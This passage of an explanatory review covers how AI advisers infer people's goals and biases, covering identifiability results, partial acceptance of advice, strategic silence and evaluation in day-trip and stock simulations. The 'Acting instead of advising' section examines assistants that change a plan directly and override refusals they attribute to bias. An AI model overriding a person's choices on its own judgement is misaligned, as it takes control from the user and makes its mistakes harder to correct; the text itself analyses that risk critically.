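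The researchers tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people in grid mazes. The twelve were noisy and noiseless versions of an optimal planner, a short-sighted planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and people who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would work. They measured how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum.

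| How the network modelled the person's planning | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. When people were optimal, the network that had no starting point predicted 72 per cent of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64 per cent for the network that began as an optimal planner. Yet the first network learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, so a designer who judged an assistant by how well it predicted refusals would have picked the wrong one.

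The learned planner was also less accurate than an exact calculation. For optimal people, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact planner, which assumed everybody was optimal, did better than that network for all six noiseless kinds of people, including the biased ones. But it did worse for five of the six noisy kinds, and it averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better than either, but they did not report one.

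All of these people were simulated, and learning used 8,000 demonstrations. Someone planning a single day trip can't provide nearly that many, so an AI trip planner would have to learn the bias from other people or other tasks.

### Evidence from outside the task

Even a few tasks with a known reward can help. The trip planner could ask the person to plan a practice trip for an imaginary friend who loves art and doesn't mind walking. If they still never consider a museum 600 metres away, the habit becomes a better explanation for their own refusals. This test assumes that they plan for the friend as they plan for themselves. Economists use the same approach to study beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't jointly identify a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting, but that a known reward makes the beliefs easier to identify.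 One of its examples is a server in a sport, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. A baker's reward is less clear, since a baker who makes too few croissants may expect few customers or may hate throwing food away.

The assistant could also ask the person for a reason. "I hate long walks" and "I didn't look that far" call for different responses from the assistant, so the answer may be more informative than dozens of refusals. However, an answer is also behaviour, and the assistant needs a model of when people describe themselves accurately. De Peuter and Kaski assume that people are unaware of their biases and can't describe their goals precisely. Then a biased person may say "it's too far" and sound just like somebody who dislikes walking.

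Data from other people can show which patterns are common. If art lovers, tram lovers and garden lovers all refuse stops more than 500 metres away, the assistant can better predict what the next person will refuse. It still can't tell whether these people share a habit or a dislike of walking. Pooling their data separates the two only if the designer also assumes something about how biases and tastes vary between people, such as that most biases are widely shared while tastes are not.

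Evidence about how a person reached a decision may be more revealing than the decision itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Someone who could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's behaviour could tell which goal she had, provided they understood what each step in her reasoning meant. The trip planner's records of what the person looked at provide similar but weaker evidence. Somebody who opened the museum's page and studied the walking route has considered going, so the 500-metre habit is a poor explanation for their refusal.

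### What remains unknown when the bias is known

Knowing exactly how a person plans does not always reveal their reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for people who follow the softmax rule with true Q-values. Their behaviour stays the same if every reward changes as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ assigns any number to each state, and γ is the discount rate, which multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The change adds a bonus when the person enters a state and subtracts it when they leave. For example, if the day-tripper doesn't discount, rewarding them for each site as they add it leads to the same choices as rewarding them for the value of the whole trip at the end. This ambiguity is usually harmless, because the same trips are best under both rewards.

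Discounting becomes harmful when it makes people change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. They can also go home instead of buying or instead of exercising. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy. Once they have the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

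An assistant can't learn from these choices whether a reminder to exercise is good advice. A second person with the same discounting might gain 1 from owning a membership, lose 1 by exercising and get nothing from it afterwards. Like the person in the example, they would value buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so the two would behave identically, even with noise, and refuse the reminder equally often. Without discounting, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14 to the first person, who benefits from it later, and −1 to the second, who just likes being a member, so the reminder is good advice only for the first.

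Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly all decision problems of limited length, any reward can be replaced with another that leaves a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour unchanged but changes which actions are best for someone who discounts at almost any steady rate. This holds even if the observer knows the person's complete policy and exact discounting.

Changing the task can help separate a bias from a preference. With a choice precision of 1, both gym members exercise 27 per cent of the time. If the benefits arrived one step later, exercising would be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the member who wants them, and that member would exercise only 0.2 per cent of the time. The other would still exercise 27 per cent of the time. The assistant can use this test only if it already knows how the person discounts future benefits.

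Comparisons between pairs of options have a similar problem. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of choosing option *i* over option *j* are

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

The *v* terms are the values of the options, β measures how much attention the person gives those values, and η is a default pull towards one option. Someone who picks the gallery over the museum nine times in ten has log-odds of about 2.2. With full attention (β = 1), they may value the gallery more by 2.2 and have no default pull, or they may value the museum more by 1 and have a default pull of 3.2 towards the gallery. If the defaults are free to vary, any values fit, so however many choices the assistant sees, only its prior can favour one set of values over another. Ruling out defaults reveals which option the person prefers, provided β is above zero, but not by how much.

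Biechy and colleagues found that choices alone also cannot separate a person's misperception of the world from a difference in the world itself. Suppose somebody notices only half of their good restaurant meals and never mistakes a bad meal for a good one. A restaurant that is good 80 per cent of the time then seems good 40 per cent of the time. This person chooses restaurants exactly like someone who perceives every meal correctly in a town where each restaurant serves good meals half as often. Given up to 800 simulated choices, trained classifiers told the two apart no better than chance. An observer who could also see the actual results did learn to tell them apart. It is still unknown whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias, which changes with a person's beliefs.

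These results may seem to conflict with *Human irrationality*, in which Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias in 20 random environments and gave the observer the correct model of each bias. For seven of the eight, at one or more strengths of the bias, the observer learned more about the reward from 30 actions by a biased person than from 30 by a rational one. The exception was loss aversion, in which people care more about losses than about gains. Optimism helped the observer most.

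The difference comes from what the observer knew beforehand. Chan, Critch and Dragan allowed only 64 possible reward functions in each environment, so a known bias could make the person act differently under each one, like the optimist near the hole. Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function, which means some other reward will always fit the same moves. An observer who got the bias wrong, by treating a biased person as merely noisy, sometimes made worse estimates than one who ignored the person's behaviour altogether.

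### What an advising assistant assumes

De Peuter and Kaski cite the impossibility result and avoid it by making assumptions. Their assistant can infer both goals and biases within a single trip because the designer has already ruled out most of the alternatives.

| Assumption | In the day trip | An explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A known family of rewards | People differ only in their favourite topics and tolerance for high prices | The person likes compact trips |
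| A known family of biases | The 500-metre habit is present or absent, and people otherwise tend to choose what looks best to them | The person chooses what they like least |
| Known dynamics | The assistant knows the available actions, their effects and the discount rate | The museum is shut, and only the person knows |
| Fixed parameters | Tastes and habits stay the same throughout the planning | The person came to like art halfway through |

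The assistant also needs prior probabilities, which decide between any explanations in these families that fit equally well.

De Peuter and Kaski say their assumption about rewards is not very restrictive, because the family could include every reward function. Their general definition does allow this, but a family that broad would include rewards for a person who prefers compact trips and for one who dislikes the act of adding a distant stop. The assistant might predict refusals just as well, but it could no longer tell whether they were mistakes. In the experiments, it learned about the habit quickly because no reward in the narrow family could produce the same choices.

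Fixed parameters may be the hardest assumption to defend for somebody planning a trip in an unfamiliar city, because that person learns about the city as they go. They may reject a suggestion early on because they don't know something they will have learned by the afternoon. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who start out choosing badly and improve. They prove that an observer can infer the reward under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. An assistant that allows for learning therefore has to make an assumption about how the person changes instead of assuming that they stay the same.

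## Choosing what to recommend and when to stay silent

An assistant that knew a person's goals and biases exactly would still have to work out what to recommend. Recommending the action that would be best for the person can leave them worse off than giving no advice at all. Dieckow and Murena show this with a two-decision problem. In the first decision, the person chooses between a safe move, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task, and a risky move, which gives no reward and leads to the second decision. There, one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a reward of -1.

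The best plan is to take the risky move and then the option that pays 1. An inexperienced person would take the safe move if left alone, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second decision. Suppose the assistant recommends the best plan, and the person follows each recommendation with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At the second decision, they follow the advice with probability α and gain 1. The rest of the time they choose at random, which earns zero on average, so reaching the second decision is worth α to them. They get there with probability α and take the safe 0.5 with probability 1 − α. Their expected reward is therefore

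$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.5 + \alpha\times\alpha = \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

If α is 0.3, this comes to 0.44, less than the 0.5 the person would have earned without advice. Subtracting 0.5 from the formula leaves α(α − 1/2), so the advice helps only if α is above one half and does the most harm when α is one quarter.

If the person follows the first recommendation with probability α₁ and the second with probability α₂, the advice changes their expected reward by α₁(α₂ − 1/2). So α₂ determines whether the advice helps or harms, and α₁ only sets the size of the effect. Making the first recommendation more persuasive would therefore hurt anyone who follows the second less than half the time.

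Our day-tripper could have the same trouble with the four-hour boat tour. Suppose the person agrees to remove the tour, which lowers the trip's value by 0.167. They then add each of the three replacements with probability *q* and otherwise leave its time empty. Each replacement they add raises the trip's value by 0.111. The average change is 0.333*q* − 0.167, so the trip improves on average only if *q* is above one half.

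*When Suboptimal Rules* gave a different reason for second-best advice: people often refuse the best advice because it is counterintuitive. In the two-step example, the person is equally willing to accept every recommendation, and the harm comes from what they do afterwards.

### Planning around partial acceptance

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, whose paper appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, solved the general problem for an assistant that knows α and the fallback policy π_f. Write *V*(*s*) for the total reward the person can expect from state *s* onwards with the best possible advice, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total they can expect after taking action *a* there. The two depend on each other:

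$$V(s) = \alpha \max_a Q(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_b \pi_f(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount rate and *T* is the transition rule. The recommendation affects only the first term of *V*, so the assistant should always recommend the action with the highest *Q*. Unlike in ordinary planning, *Q* allows for the person ignoring some of the later advice. In the two-step example, the second decision has a *V* of α, so the risky move has a *Q* of α and the safe move has a *Q* of 0.5. The assistant should recommend the risky move only if α is above 0.5.

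These equations describe an ordinary Markov decision process that blends each action's effects with those of the person's habits. Standard planning software can solve it, so allowing for partial acceptance adds little computation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also proved that the resulting advice never leaves the person worse off on average than their habits would. A higher α never lowers the reward the person can expect from the best advice, and above some level of α the assistant can recommend the ordinary best plan.

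Ignoring α can lead to large losses when a mistake has lasting effects. In one of their examples, the person's usual route leads to an income of 1 per period for ever. A new route pays a single bonus of 0.1 and leads to the same income, but only if the person makes the right choice halfway along it. The person's habitual choice there leads to a loss of 1 per period for ever. With a discount rate of 0.99, the usual route is worth 98.0 and the new one, if followed correctly, is worth 98.1. If the assistant recommends the new route to a person who follows half of its recommendations, that person can expect only about 49. The potential loss grows without limit as the discount rate approaches one, while the potential gain stays below 0.1.

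Partial acceptance can also help if the algorithm's plan is flawed. Suppose the person's habit on the new route led to an income of 3 per period, and the algorithm did not account for this. A person who followed half its recommendations could then expect about 147, more than from either the algorithm's plan or their usual route. An assistant with a correct model of the problem would recommend the better option itself, so this benefit depends on the assistant being wrong.

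Grand-Clément and Pauphilet used two simulated problems to measure how much ignoring α worsens outcomes. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient who may get sicker and die. Lower doses are preferred because they are less invasive.

| Problem | What the person does without advice | Largest loss from ignoring α | α above which ignoring it costs nothing |
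|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs | 13.34% | 0.88 |
| Patient | Always gives a low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Patient | Always gives a medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Patient | Always gives a high dose | Close to 0% | 0.20 |

The dose results show that the effect of rejecting advice depends heavily on the habit people fall back on. The ordinary best plan is a low dose for the two healthiest conditions and a high dose for the other three. A doctor who gives more than this makes the treatment more invasive, but one who gives less lets a sick patient get worse. The assistant therefore has most reason to change its advice when the person's habits are dangerous in the situations its advice would lead to.

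In some problems, α does not change which advice is best. For example, if a doctor's patients arrive independently and the treatment of one has no effect on the next, the assistant should recommend the best treatment each time, however often the doctor follows the advice.

### When the assistant has to learn how often people listen

Dieckow and Murena's method is for an assistant that knows neither α nor the fallback policy. The assistant keeps a posterior over the parameters of both and updates it after every response. Before each recommendation, it samples several possible people from the posterior and finds the best advice policy for each, using the kind of planning just described. It then averages these policies and draws a recommendation at random from the average. To save time, it stores policies it has already computed and starts new calculations from the ordinary best plan.

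This method recommends each action about as often as the assistant believes it to be the best advice, which can be wasteful. Suppose that in the two-step example the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that α is 0.8 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.2. Recommending the best plan would gain 0.24 in the first case and lose only 0.06 in the second, because a person who rarely listens rarely takes the risky move. The average gain would be 0.12. The method would recommend the risky move only 60 per cent of the time, so its average gain would be 0.072.

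The researchers ran five experiments with simulated people crossing a grid to reach a target. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. Landmarks attracted or repelled the people, so people on their own often strayed from the shortest route.

In the first experiment, the assistant knew α and the person's habits. Across 20 random sets of landmarks, advice that accounted for both earned more on average, and with less variation, than advice to take the best route. The difference was largest when α was low. In the second, mentioned earlier, greatly overestimating α did the most damage. In the third, the assistant had to learn about the person as it went, in a grid with strongly repellent zones. For α up to 0.3, it did significantly better than an assistant that always recommended the best route, and it matched one that knew the person's parameters.

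The fourth experiment simulated a person who moved at random, which the assistant's model did not account for. The assistant did about as well as one that recommended the best route, so the wrong model hurt its performance little there. In the fifth experiment, α decayed exponentially and the assistant could choose to say nothing. It learned to save its recommendations for critical points on the route. No human took part in any of these experiments, and Dieckow and Murena describe the grid as a toy environment.

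Underestimating α can be a worse mistake than overestimating it. In the two-step example, an assistant that thinks α is 0.8 when it is really 0.3 recommends the risky move and leaves the person 0.06 worse off. An assistant that makes the opposite mistake recommends the safe move to someone who would have earned 0.74 from the best plan, and leaves them 0.24 worse off. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that planning for the lowest plausible α is best in the worst case. It protects people from ending up worse off than they would be without advice, but it may deprive someone who usually follows advice of a large gain.

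### A planner that tests its guesses about the person

A fixed α leaves out the person's judgement of each recommendation, and Dieckow and Murena's method gives no credit to advice for what the assistant would learn from the response. De Peuter and Kaski designed a planner that deals with both. It predicts the effects of each recommendation with the two-stage response model. Since that model depends on goals and biases that the assistant does not know, the planner imagines many possible people and simulates how advice would turn out for each of them. One simulation goes like this:

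1. The planner draws an imaginary person, with a full set of goals and biases, from the posterior.
2. Starting from the current trip, it picks a recommendation to try.
3. It uses the response model to simulate what this person would do, then works out the new trip.
4. It scores the change with this person's own reward function.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the same person until it reaches a limit on depth or has just tried a recommendation for the first time at that point.
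6. It updates the average score of every recommendation it tried along the way.

In the day trip, the planner runs 750,000 of these simulations for each recommendation, drawing a new person every time. It then makes the first-round recommendation with the highest average score.

The simulations form a tree that branches at each recommendation and each response. Two rounds of recommendations among 100 sites, with a response in between, already allow about a million paths, so the planner can't explore them all thoroughly. At each point it tries the recommendation that maximises

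$$\bar{Q}(h,a') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a')}}$$

Here *h* is the sequence of recommendations and trips so far, and Q̄ is the average score of recommendation *a′* after *h*. *N*(*h*) is the number of simulations that have reached *h*, and *N*(*h*, *a′*) is the number of those that tried *a′* next. The first term favours recommendations that have scored well, the second favours those the planner has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them. This is a standard rule for Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use to choose moves.

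The planner never has to calculate how useful a response would be as evidence, because the tree accounts for this by putting different kinds of imaginary people on different branches. Suppose the assistant has two recommendations left and thinks the person is equally likely to love art or trams. It could first recommend a park, which everybody would accept and which is worth 0.05, or a small gallery, which only art lovers would accept and which is worth 0.06 to them. It could then recommend an art museum or a tram depot, each worth 0.10 to people who like that kind of thing and refused by everyone else.

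If the planner recommends the park first, art lovers and tram lovers stay on the same branch. Any site it recommends next suits only half of them and earns 0.05 on average, bringing the total to 0.10. If it recommends the gallery first, art lovers go to a branch where the trip includes the gallery, and tram lovers go to one where it does not. The museum does best on the first branch and the depot on the second, so the second recommendation always earns 0.10. The gallery earns only 0.03 on average in the first round, but the total is 0.13. The planner recommends the gallery first because the response will improve its next recommendation.

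De Peuter and Kaski adapted this method from an earlier planner that knew the reward but was uncertain about the effects of its actions. They rejected three alternatives. The first was to plan as if later responses would not change the assistant's beliefs, as the weaker planner does in Zhu and colleagues' two-round task. The second, which is close to Dieckow and Murena's method, was to draw one possible person and advise as if that guess were correct. De Peuter and Kaski say this gives highly variable results. The third was a sampling method from the 2014 model of assistance, but it would not have handled so many possible recommendations.

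The planner looks only two recommendations ahead in the day trip and four in the stock problem, and it counts anything after that as zero. It therefore wouldn't recommend that our day-tripper give up the boat tour, because two moves cover only the loss of the tour and one of the three replacements that make up for it. The assistant would need to look three moves ahead to break even and four to find the full benefit, so it has the same weakness here as a short-sighted person.

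Looking further ahead would add to an already long computing time. Each run of the day-trip experiment took an average of 10 hours and 10 minutes of processor time, or about 20 minutes for each of the 30 interactions. The stock problem took just over three hours for 50 interactions. Most of the difficulty is that predicting even one response requires a separate search to work out how an imaginary person would rate their options. De Peuter and Kaski reduced the work by storing earlier results and drawing people from a subsample of 100 particles instead of all 1,024. Several processors can share the simulations, but a tourist waiting for advice would still need a faster method. One possibility is to train the assistant beforehand, as Zhu and colleagues did with their reminders for forgetful people.

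### When to say nothing

If α is fixed and the goal is known, recommending the best action is never worse than staying silent, because the person either takes that action or does what they would have done anyway. In practice, advice also interrupts people and wears out their patience. A driver whose car warns them about the walls of their own garage every evening may learn to ignore its warnings everywhere else.

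*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models this by letting α, the probability that the person follows advice, change over time. The person makes a series of decisions. Without advice, they are always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct. The assistant cannot see α, so it has to estimate it from whether each decision was right.

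After each decision, α changes according to how useful advice was or would have been:

- If the person received advice but would have been right without it, α falls to α(1 − η).
- If the person would have been wrong without advice, α rises to α + (1 − α)η, whether they followed the advice, ignored it or received none.
- If the person received no advice and was right, α stays the same.

The parameter η, set to 0.3 in the main simulation, controls the speed of these changes. Twenty pieces of unnecessary advice in a row would reduce α from 1 to below 0.001. If the person then reached an unfamiliar situation, they would ignore the first warning and have only a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the assistant had stayed silent until then, α would still be 1 and the person would follow the warning.

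The assistant can use these rules to compare speaking with staying silent. Let *p* be the chance that the person is right without help. Compared with saying nothing, advice raises their chance of being right this time by α(1 − *p*) and lowers the average α for the next decision by ηα*p*. In an unfamiliar situation, with *p* at 0.3, the immediate gain is 0.7α and the loss of attention is 0.09α, so the assistant should speak. When *p* is 1, there is no gain and the loss is 0.3α, so it should stay silent.

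In a single illustrative simulation of 100 decisions, Steyvers and Mayer compared three assistants, with the situation switching between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 decisions. The person was right 91 per cent of the time with an assistant that planned when to stay silent, 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with no advice. In their wider set of simulations, where situations changed at random, planned silence had a smaller advantage over constant advice.

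| Change to the simulation | Planned silence | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| α changes more slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Person is right 70% of the time in unfamiliar situations | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Person is right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

Silence is most useful when the person's attention recovers slowly and they need no help in familiar situations. In the last row, the person makes enough mistakes even in familiar situations that the best policy is to advise every time.

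The model rests on strong assumptions that Steyvers and Mayer did not test on people. In the model, someone who acts on a warning knows whether they would have been right without it, but a real driver who brakes when told to may never find out. The advice in the model is also always correct. If it were sometimes wrong, constant advice would sometimes mislead people as well as tire them, and they would have good reasons to lower α that are not in the model. The person also can't switch the assistant off for good. If they could, unnecessary advice would do more harm.

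### Learning which moments matter

Chen and colleagues take another approach, subtracting a fixed penalty from the assistant's reward for every recommendation. They proved that if the assistant still chooses to speak, then speaking and continuing to advise well is better than staying silent for the rest of the task by at least the size of the penalty. A designer can therefore raise the penalty gradually to find the moments when advice matters most. Since few people could say how large the penalty should be, the designer can instead limit the number of recommendations, for example to an average of no more than three per task.

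They tested the fee in a version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which a player steers a bird across a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player always went for the nearest stars, and another focused on avoiding the nearest walls. The first part of the course had mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third had both. With a fee of 0.3 stars, the assistant helped each player where that player's habits were likely to fail. It advised the star-chasing player almost only in the second and third parts, and the cautious player mostly in the first and third.

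Chen and colleagues' model of refusal also gives a reason for silence that does not depend on a fee, because in it a recommendation can make an action less likely. The model defines acceptance as the total probability that the person takes the recommended action. Their players took a recommended double jump 70 per cent of the time, so in this model a player who would have made the jump 95 per cent of the time anyway becomes less likely to make it once the assistant recommends it. In Dieckow and Murena's formula, a recommendation can only make an action more likely. Some people do resist being told to do what they had already planned, but a designer should test whether advice has this effect before building it into the model.

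Chen and colleagues also studied how an assistant can learn when to advise. If the assistant knows the game and the player's habits but not how often the player listens, it starts by assuming the player follows all advice and lowers that estimate as refusals accumulate. If it knows none of these things, it first explores the game, then uses what it learned to plan for any fee or budget. In one test, it explored with a budget of one recommendation and could then find nearly optimal advice for budgets of two to five without exploring again.

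Starting with an optimistic estimate is the opposite of planning for the lowest plausible α. Optimism suits someone who will play the game many times, because the early mistakes do little harm and teach the assistant something. Caution is better for someone planning a single day trip, who would suffer from those mistakes and benefit little from what the assistant learns.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built an assistant that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person decide. In a large experiment with real people, it improved decisions significantly more than fixed approaches to advising did, and people learned more and responded better to the advice they received. This supports selective advice in general, but it does not show that attention rises and falls as Steyvers and Mayer assume.

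An assistant may also need to stay silent because people can give its recommendations too much weight. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker whose preferences change when they see a recommendation. For example, an official may approve a claim they have good reason to doubt, because overruling the software could lead to an audit. The recommendation then has more influence than its information justifies. In this model, withholding some recommendations can improve decisions, because people can use what they know without having to justify overruling the software.

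### Acting instead of advising

If a person keeps refusing good advice because of a bias, changing the wording or timing may not be enough. De Peuter and Kaski's second assistant plans in the same way as the first, but it can also change the trip directly, and the effects of those changes do not depend on the person. In the day trip, it added sites before making any recommendations. This enlarged the route, so more of the remaining sites were within 500 metres of it, and people with the 500-metre habit accepted more of the early recommendations.

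Whether the assistant should add something to the plan directly or only recommend it depends on how well the person can tell good advice from bad. Suppose again that the museum would add 0.08 to the value of the trip for somebody who likes art and subtract 0.05 for anyone else. A person without the habit accepts the museum nine times in ten if they like art and one time in ten if they do not. The assistant must be at least 85 per cent sure that they like art before adding the museum directly does better on average than recommending it. A person with the habit accepts it one time in twenty whatever their tastes, so their refusals are almost no evidence of whether the museum is good for them. For them, adding it directly does better once the assistant is more than 38 per cent sure that they like art.

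The calculation makes the assistant most willing to override people it believes are biased. If someone prefers compact trips and the assistant mistakes that preference for the 500-metre habit, it will override refusals that were right.

Direct changes also make the assistant's mistakes harder to correct. The person planning the day trip can remove an unwanted site on a later turn, but only if they think of it. In the two-stage model, they refuse a suggestion by comparing two options, but to remove a site they must first pick that action from a hundred. Suppose a museum lowers the trip's value by 0.05, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 20. If the assistant suggests the museum, the person refuses it 73 per cent of the time. If the assistant has already added it and no other change would affect the trip's value, they think of removing it on only about 1 per cent of turns. Real people would probably notice a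 new stop more often than that. Even so, an assistant that acts should announce each change and offer to undo it, so that the person again has only two options to compare. The baker's assistant could not offer this once the croissants were baked.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise between advising and acting. An AI agent narrows the available actions to a shorter list, and the person must choose from that list. In a study with 1,600 participants who played a game about containing wildfires, people using this system did better than either people or the AI alone. The designer can adjust how much control the person keeps by changing the length of the list, from one action, which is automation, to every action, which leaves the person to decide unaided. A person with private information loses more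 than the length of the list suggests if it omits the one option they know to be good.

Acting also gives the assistant less evidence about the person's goals and biases, because the result of a direct change does not depend on them. The assistant learns nothing about them until the person responds. De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistants with one that acted by default but could hand any decision back to the person. In the stock problem, that assistant never handed a decision back.

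## Testing whether the model helps the person

Inferring a person's goals and biases takes hours of computing, which is worthwhile only if the person ends up better off by their own standards. A fair test therefore scores the result with the person's own reward function, ω. This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher chose ω, but hard with real people, because biases distort the choices that would reveal their goals. Biechy and colleagues point out that systems which adapt to a user increasingly treat the user's behaviour as the truth about their preferences. If we judged an assistant by our day-tripper's behaviour, one that never mentioned anything more than 500 metres away would score very well, although the day-tripper would miss the museum.

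One solution is for the researcher to assign participants a goal without telling the assistant. For example, the researcher could give them a card offering money for visiting art museums and tram depots. The assistant would still have to infer the goal, and the researcher could score every trip exactly. However, people may plan differently for an assigned goal than for their own.

The test also needs an unassisted group, because people make many good choices alone. It should measure the person's effort too, since an assistant that needed two hundred answers to plan one day out would be little help. To test the bias model, the researcher needs comparison assistants that give the same kind of advice but assume that everybody has the bias, or that nobody does. Without them, a good result might come from advice in general rather than from inferring whether the person has the bias.

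### The day trip

De Peuter and Kaski ran their day-trip simulation 75 times, each time with 100 new sites and a new simulated person. About half of these people had the 500-metre habit. In each run, they tested every method on the same person and sites, so they could compare the methods run by run.

| Method | How it learns what the person wants | Who changes the trip |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | It doesn't | The person |
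| Advice | From the person's responses to recommendations | The person |
| Advice plus automation | From the same responses | Either |
| Watch, then automate | From watching the person plan alone for up to 30 turns | The assistant, starting again from an empty trip |
| Ask, then automate | From asking which of two trips the person prefers | The assistant |
| Partial automation | From the turns it hands back to the person | Mostly the assistant |

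The two methods that watched the person also inferred the person's bias, so they were not at a disadvantage from leaving it out. The comparison measured success by the value of the trip after a given number of interactions, each of which was one action by the person or one answer to a question.

From 18 interactions onwards, people who received advice had significantly better trips than those using any of the automating methods or no help. With advice, trips improved slowly at first because they began empty and the person had to add each site in a separate interaction. The assistant that could both give advice and change the trip avoided this delay and beat all the baselines from 8 interactions onwards.

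The advising assistant learned the person's goals slightly more accurately than the automating methods did, but De Peuter and Kaski thought this difference too small to explain the result. Their main explanation is that the person usually ignores a bad recommendation, while a bad automatic change makes the trip worse.

Counting interactions gives equal weight to different kinds of work. Comparing two complete day trips probably takes longer than deciding whether to add one museum. But a person receiving advice has to think of their own change and then weigh the recommendation in one interaction. A test with real people could measure minutes instead.

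De Peuter and Kaski also compared the methods by the number of changes made to the trip, regardless of who made them. This comparison favoured the methods that watch or ask, because they started with what they had learned from 30 earlier interactions. The method that had watched the person improved the trip faster at first, but the advising assistants overtook it after about ten changes.

To find out whether inferring the habit mattered, the researchers tested two more advising assistants, one that assumed nobody had the habit and one that assumed everybody did. The assistant that inferred the habit was significantly better than both after 11 interactions. Inferring the habit brought no benefit before that, because an interesting site nearby is a good recommendation whether or not a person has the habit. The difference appeared once the good nearby sites had run out.

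Each of the fixed assumptions was wrong for about half of the simulated people. If nineteen in twenty people had the habit, an assistant that assumed everyone had it would rarely be wrong, and inferring it for each person would help little. The benefit of inference therefore depends on how much people differ and how well the assistant can tell them apart.

In a further 50 runs, nobody had the habit and the assistant knew this. Advice then beat all the baselines from 9 interactions onward instead of 18, and letting the assistant change the trip directly brought no significant gain. The habit had limited the useful recommendations the assistant could make, but not the changes it could make itself.

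### The stock problem

The second experiment had 20 runs of 50 periods each. In every period, a simulated manager chose how much of three products to make, up to 12 units in total. The assistant was not given the profit on each product, the cost of storage or the cost of turning customers away. It was also not given the manager's bias, θ, which sets how far above or below average demand the manager plans.

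The last column below shows how much each method closed the gap between no assistance and an automated system that knew the manager's true goals.

| Method | Average total reward | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 | 0% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 62% |
| Watch, then automate | 165.6 | 66% |
| Advice, assuming pessimism | 173.3 | 78% |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 | 80% |
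| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 | 81% |
| Advice, assuming optimism | 179.9 | 88% |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 | 97% |
| Automation with the true goals | 187.6 | 100% |

The figure for watching and then automating comes from taking over after 10 periods, the best of several versions. The standard errors of these averages range from 7.6 to 11.7, which is larger than some of the gaps between methods. However, much of that spread probably arises because some managers had more profitable products than others. Every method advised the same 20 managers, so a paired test can detect a small advantage that recurs from run to run. By that test, the assistant that inferred the bias was significantly better than the three that assumed one.

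Most of the benefit came from having an adviser at all. Advice raised the reward by 61.8 points when the assistant inferred the bias and by 51.8 when it wrongly assumed that managers had none. Inferring the bias therefore accounted for about a sixth of the gain. The share may be smaller for real managers, because the simulated biases were large and milder ones would leave less to correct. Under the distribution De Peuter and Kaski used, nearly half of the managers planned for demand more than one standard deviation from the average.

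The best method also depended on how much time the manager could spare. If the manager would take part in only a few decisions, automating from the start using the prior alone worked best. From 19 interactions onward, advice plus automation did significantly better than every other method, until advice alone overtook it at 50 interactions, when the manager had taken part in every decision.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of success

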